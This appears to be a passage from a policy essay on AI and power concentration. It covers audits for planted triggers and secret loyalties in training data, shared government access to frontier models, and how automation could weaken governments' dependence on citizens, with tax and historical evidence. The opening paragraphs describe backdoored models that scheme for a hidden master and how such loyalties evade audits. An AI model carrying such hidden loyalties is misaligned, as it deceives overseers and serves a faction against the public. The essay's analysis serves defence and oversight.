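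Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples and picked out the planted conversations, though less accurately when they were rarer. Planted conversations made up at least 3 per cent of the data in every test, and a careful plotter might use far fewer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes. An auditor who read 100 random documents out of a million would have a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one of those 250. A serious audit would therefore have to use software to check all the data.

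A model that schemes for its master in situations nobody planned for is much more dangerous than one that only responds to a simple trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme this way but might soon be able to. They want developers to keep logs that nobody can alter and records of where training data came from, to examine the weights as well as the model's behaviour, and to monitor models in use. The records are essential because an executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model could otherwise show auditors a copy of the data with the evidence removed.

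Another proposal is for American intelligence agencies to test developers' security by trying to break in. These tests would help protect against foreign spies and perhaps a disloyal executive, but not against a president who controls the agencies. Some auditors should therefore answer to Congress or the courts. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company picks its own auditors.

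### Access shared among branches of government

Davidson and colleagues also propose giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no group can get far ahead of the people who are supposed to check it. In the American government, Congress and the courts would get each new model at the same time as the president. They would need security-cleared staff who know how to use it, and computers that the executive branch could not switch off. The government could start modestly by letting the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, use each model from the day the NSA receives it.

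If a few dozen people working for Congress and the courts had access to Mythos, they could look for weaknesses in the government's own systems and check what officials told them about a model. The usual objection is that every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely, but these users would add little to that risk because about 200 organisations already had permission to use Mythos in June 2026.

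Shared access would not stop a president whose army already consisted of machines that obeyed only him. The paper therefore also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not spread through all of them. The suppliers would have to be truly independent, since models trained on each other's answers might share the same flaw. Presidents have little reason to accept these limits voluntarily, so Congress would probably have to make them a condition of military AI funding.

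## How citizens could lose influence without a seizure of power

A government could stop answering to its citizens without a coup or any other illegal act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments treat people fairly well largely because they need them, and that AI could slowly remove that need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about states and companies. Its title refers to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect most of their people.

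### What governments need from people

People influence a government openly when they vote, protest or go to court. They also have influence because the government needs their work, taxes and obedience. A government that lives on taxes from skilled work has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to keep its recruits' families content. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may protect people more than voting does. This protection is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

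Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks, but AI may be able to do those too. Drago and Laine describe how this could happen inside a large firm. The firm first hires fewer junior staff, because AI does their work for less. It lays off the remaining juniors in the next recession, then replaces its managers, starting with the lowest level. A firm that refuses to automate loses business to competitors. Regulation, unions and sceptical bosses could slow this down, and Drago and Laine expect physical work to last longer because robots lag behind. Governments have similar reasons to automate. AI officials would cost less and would not build up power bases of their own, and rival states may already be using them.

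The state then has less incentive to look after its citizens. If most tax comes from AI companies, training another engineer adds little to revenue, and a strike by human workers does little damage. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are well off and still hold elections, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the laws mean, and voters have little effect on either. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford basic necessities.

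Citizens could lose influence even if everyone obeyed every law on AI. Training military AI to refuse illegal orders would not prevent this, because nobody would need to give one.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving people the money, would reverse governments' dependence on their citizens. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative. Under this remedy, citizens would rely on government payments and would have to stay on good terms with whoever sets them. Public shares in AI companies would have the same weakness if officials could change the dividend.

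### Why restricting access would not prevent it

People lose their jobs when employers use AI, whether or not the public can download the model. A restriction that lets a few licensed companies sell AI services therefore leaves the threat to jobs in place and may concentrate the income in those companies.

Suppose an AI system that costs $5,000 a year to run can do a job that now costs an employer $60,000 a year. If many developers offer such a system, competition pushes the price towards $5,000, and most of the savings go to employers and their customers. If the government allows only one developer to sell it, that developer might charge $50,000 and keep $45,000. The worker loses the job either way. But an employer would not pay $50,000 to replace someone who costs $40,000, so the restriction could slow the loss of jobs while making a single company much richer.

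A government could ban all commercial use of AI, as Congress in effect did with nuclear power in 1946. This would protect private-sector jobs, but the state could still use AI to replace its own soldiers and officials.

Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely for this reason. They propose strengthening defences against AI-enabled attacks, which would also weaken the security argument for restricting AI to a few actors. Wide access would divide the income more evenly, but it would not necessarily restore wages, because a translator with an excellent translation system, for example, would still have to compete with everyone else who has one.

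### A budget that depends on five companies

The American government collected $5,235 billion in the year to September 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of it. Suppose that AI replaces enough paid work to halve those taxes, and that five AI companies make up the loss in equal parts. In billions of dollars:

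| Source of revenue | 2025 | Share | After the change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income and payroll taxes | 4,404 | 84% | 2,202 | 42% |
| New taxes on five AI companies | 0 | 0% | 2,202 | 42% |
| Existing corporate taxes | 452 | 9% | 452 | 9% |
| Customs duties and other receipts | 378 | 7% | 378 | 7% |

The example is simplified, because people also pay income tax on investments, but most of the money comes from pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that withheld taxes, which come mainly from pay, equalled 79 per cent of income and payroll taxes for the seven months to April.

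In 2025, a recession that cut people's tax payments by a tenth would have cost the US government $440 billion. Suppose those payments fell by half and one AI company paid $440 billion in tax, nearly as much as all American corporations paid in 2025. The same recession would then cost the government $220 billion, and losing the company would cost twice as much. Citizens would have as many votes as before, but a treasury secretary would have more reason to worry about the company moving abroad than about millions of people losing their jobs. The company could use that worry to ask for weaker safety rules or an early look at government plans. The government would also have more reason to control the company, so the two would have more influence over each other than voters had over either.

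The government would not collect this revenue automatically. To pay $2,202 billion at the current federal rate of 21 per cent, the five companies would need about $10.5 trillion in taxable profits, more than a third of the country's annual output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) explains the shortfall: tax takes about a third of what a worker costs an employer, but when AI does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax much less and companies can often move abroad.

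Congress would therefore have to pass new taxes, or borrow and cut spending. Several people proposed taxes on AI in 2026. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on AI usage fees, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers, and Amodei floated a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model use. Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, objected that such a tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, argues that governments should act before they lose the incentive to help people who lose their jobs. There is good reason to act early, because workers can put more pressure on Congress while it still needs their taxes.

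### What oil-rich countries suggest

Oil lets a government raise money without depending much on its people, so oil-rich countries are the closest existing test of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce pressure for democracy, they could afford more police and soldiers, and their people were slower to move into the kinds of education and work that tend to encourage demands for democracy.

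But a country may depend on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing resource income generally did not make a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been, and in some of their tests it made the country slightly more democratic.

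Ross and Jørgen Andersen then re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely, but only since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. If this change explains the finding, a valuable resource hinders democracy only once the government depends on the revenue from it. High taxes on AI companies, or a state takeover, would put a government in that position, although without such taxes people who had lost their wages might get nothing.

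The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is also stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. As an established democracy, the United States is more like Norway than like most oil states.

Dictatorships also differ in how well their citizens live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* is therefore wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who make the comparison,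 argue that rulers who fear a revolt provide public services to win support. AI could remove that fear by helping the police find and stop organisers early. A ruler with capable enough AI might also not need human guards, as the rulers of oil states still do.

### What mass armies suggest

Kulveit and colleagues take from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that governments gave people schools and political rights partly because they needed them as soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of twenty countries over two centuries, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than those that did not. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage's explanation is that many people thought it fair for factory owners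 to pay more if they were profiting from a war in which the state made poor men risk their lives.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) argues that railways made it possible to move and supply millions of soldiers, and that precise long-range weapons later reduced the need for them. The top American income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. The timing fits the idea that people get less from the state when it needs them less, but competition for investment and a change in economic opinion also pushed rates down, so smaller armies explain at most part of the fall.

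Voting rights have only loosely followed states' need for their citizens in war. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after relying on both during the First World War, but New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without such a war. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and 18-year-olds kept the vote after it stopped drafting men two years later.

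People can often keep a right after the original reason for it has gone, but they can more easily lose a favorable tax rate, which legislators can change every year. Eighteen-year-olds in the United States kept the vote after the draft ended, but the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers. No country has yet tested whether rights survive when its government needs people for neither work nor taxes.

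### Votes and courts

Elections give people influence that doesn't depend on what they earn. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally responsible, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Retired people are good evidence of this influence. Most do no paid work and none serve in the army, but Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support the elderly, cost $2.561 trillion in fiscal year 2025, more than a third of federal spending. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits.

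The comparison is imperfect because today's pensioners paid into these programmes for decades, and today's workers want the programmes to still exist when they retire. But it shows that a democracy can spend heavily on people whose work it no longer needs. Public worry about jobs also helped Democrats in the November 2026 midterms, so voters can respond before most of the damage is done.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that free elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of power, and that rich companies lawfully avoid tax on much of their profit. It goes too far in calling democracy impotent against AI, but companies that paid two-fifths of the government's revenue would certainly have more influence over a tax bill than they have now. Courts could protect people from a government that cancelled an election, but they could do much less about a legislature that held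 every election on time and let schools decline, because courts cannot make politicians depend on their voters.

### How fast this could happen

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society at a pace set by people and organisations. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform during this time, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a few years, but it does not show that people will remain necessary in the end. A slow pace is also consistent with the view of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a gradual process.

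Employment studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether the process has begun. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear drop in total employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

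The American and French results match the start of the process that Drago and Laine describe, when firms stop hiring junior workers but keep everyone else. The results don't show that the later stages will follow.

Federal tax receipts show no shift from wages to corporate profits so far. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that corporate income tax fell by 24 per cent in the first nine months of the budget year, while income and payroll taxes rose. A 2025 law that lets companies deduct more of their investment probably explains some of the fall. A company that spends heavily on data centres can therefore replace workers for years before it pays much tax on the resulting profits.

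### Who would still have influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that governments may lose interest in most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to the people who own the AI, the land and the factories. The leaders of a few states and companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before competition drove them from power, and truthful AI could warn them. The reply therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. It considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power even though AI does what people intend than that power becomes extremely concentrated or that AI which doesn't do what people intend causes a catastrophe.

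This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but even if it is right, people who live on wages and own no shares would still lose influence. About as few people would hold power as after a successful coup, even though nobody had planned one.

The reply also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, with better evidence and better AI to help them. That is true of many problems, but waiting makes this one harder to fix, because the people with most reason to object lose bargaining power as it grows. A general strike over a new tax on AI would frighten a government that gets 84 per cent of its revenue from people's earnings much more than one that gets 42 per cent.
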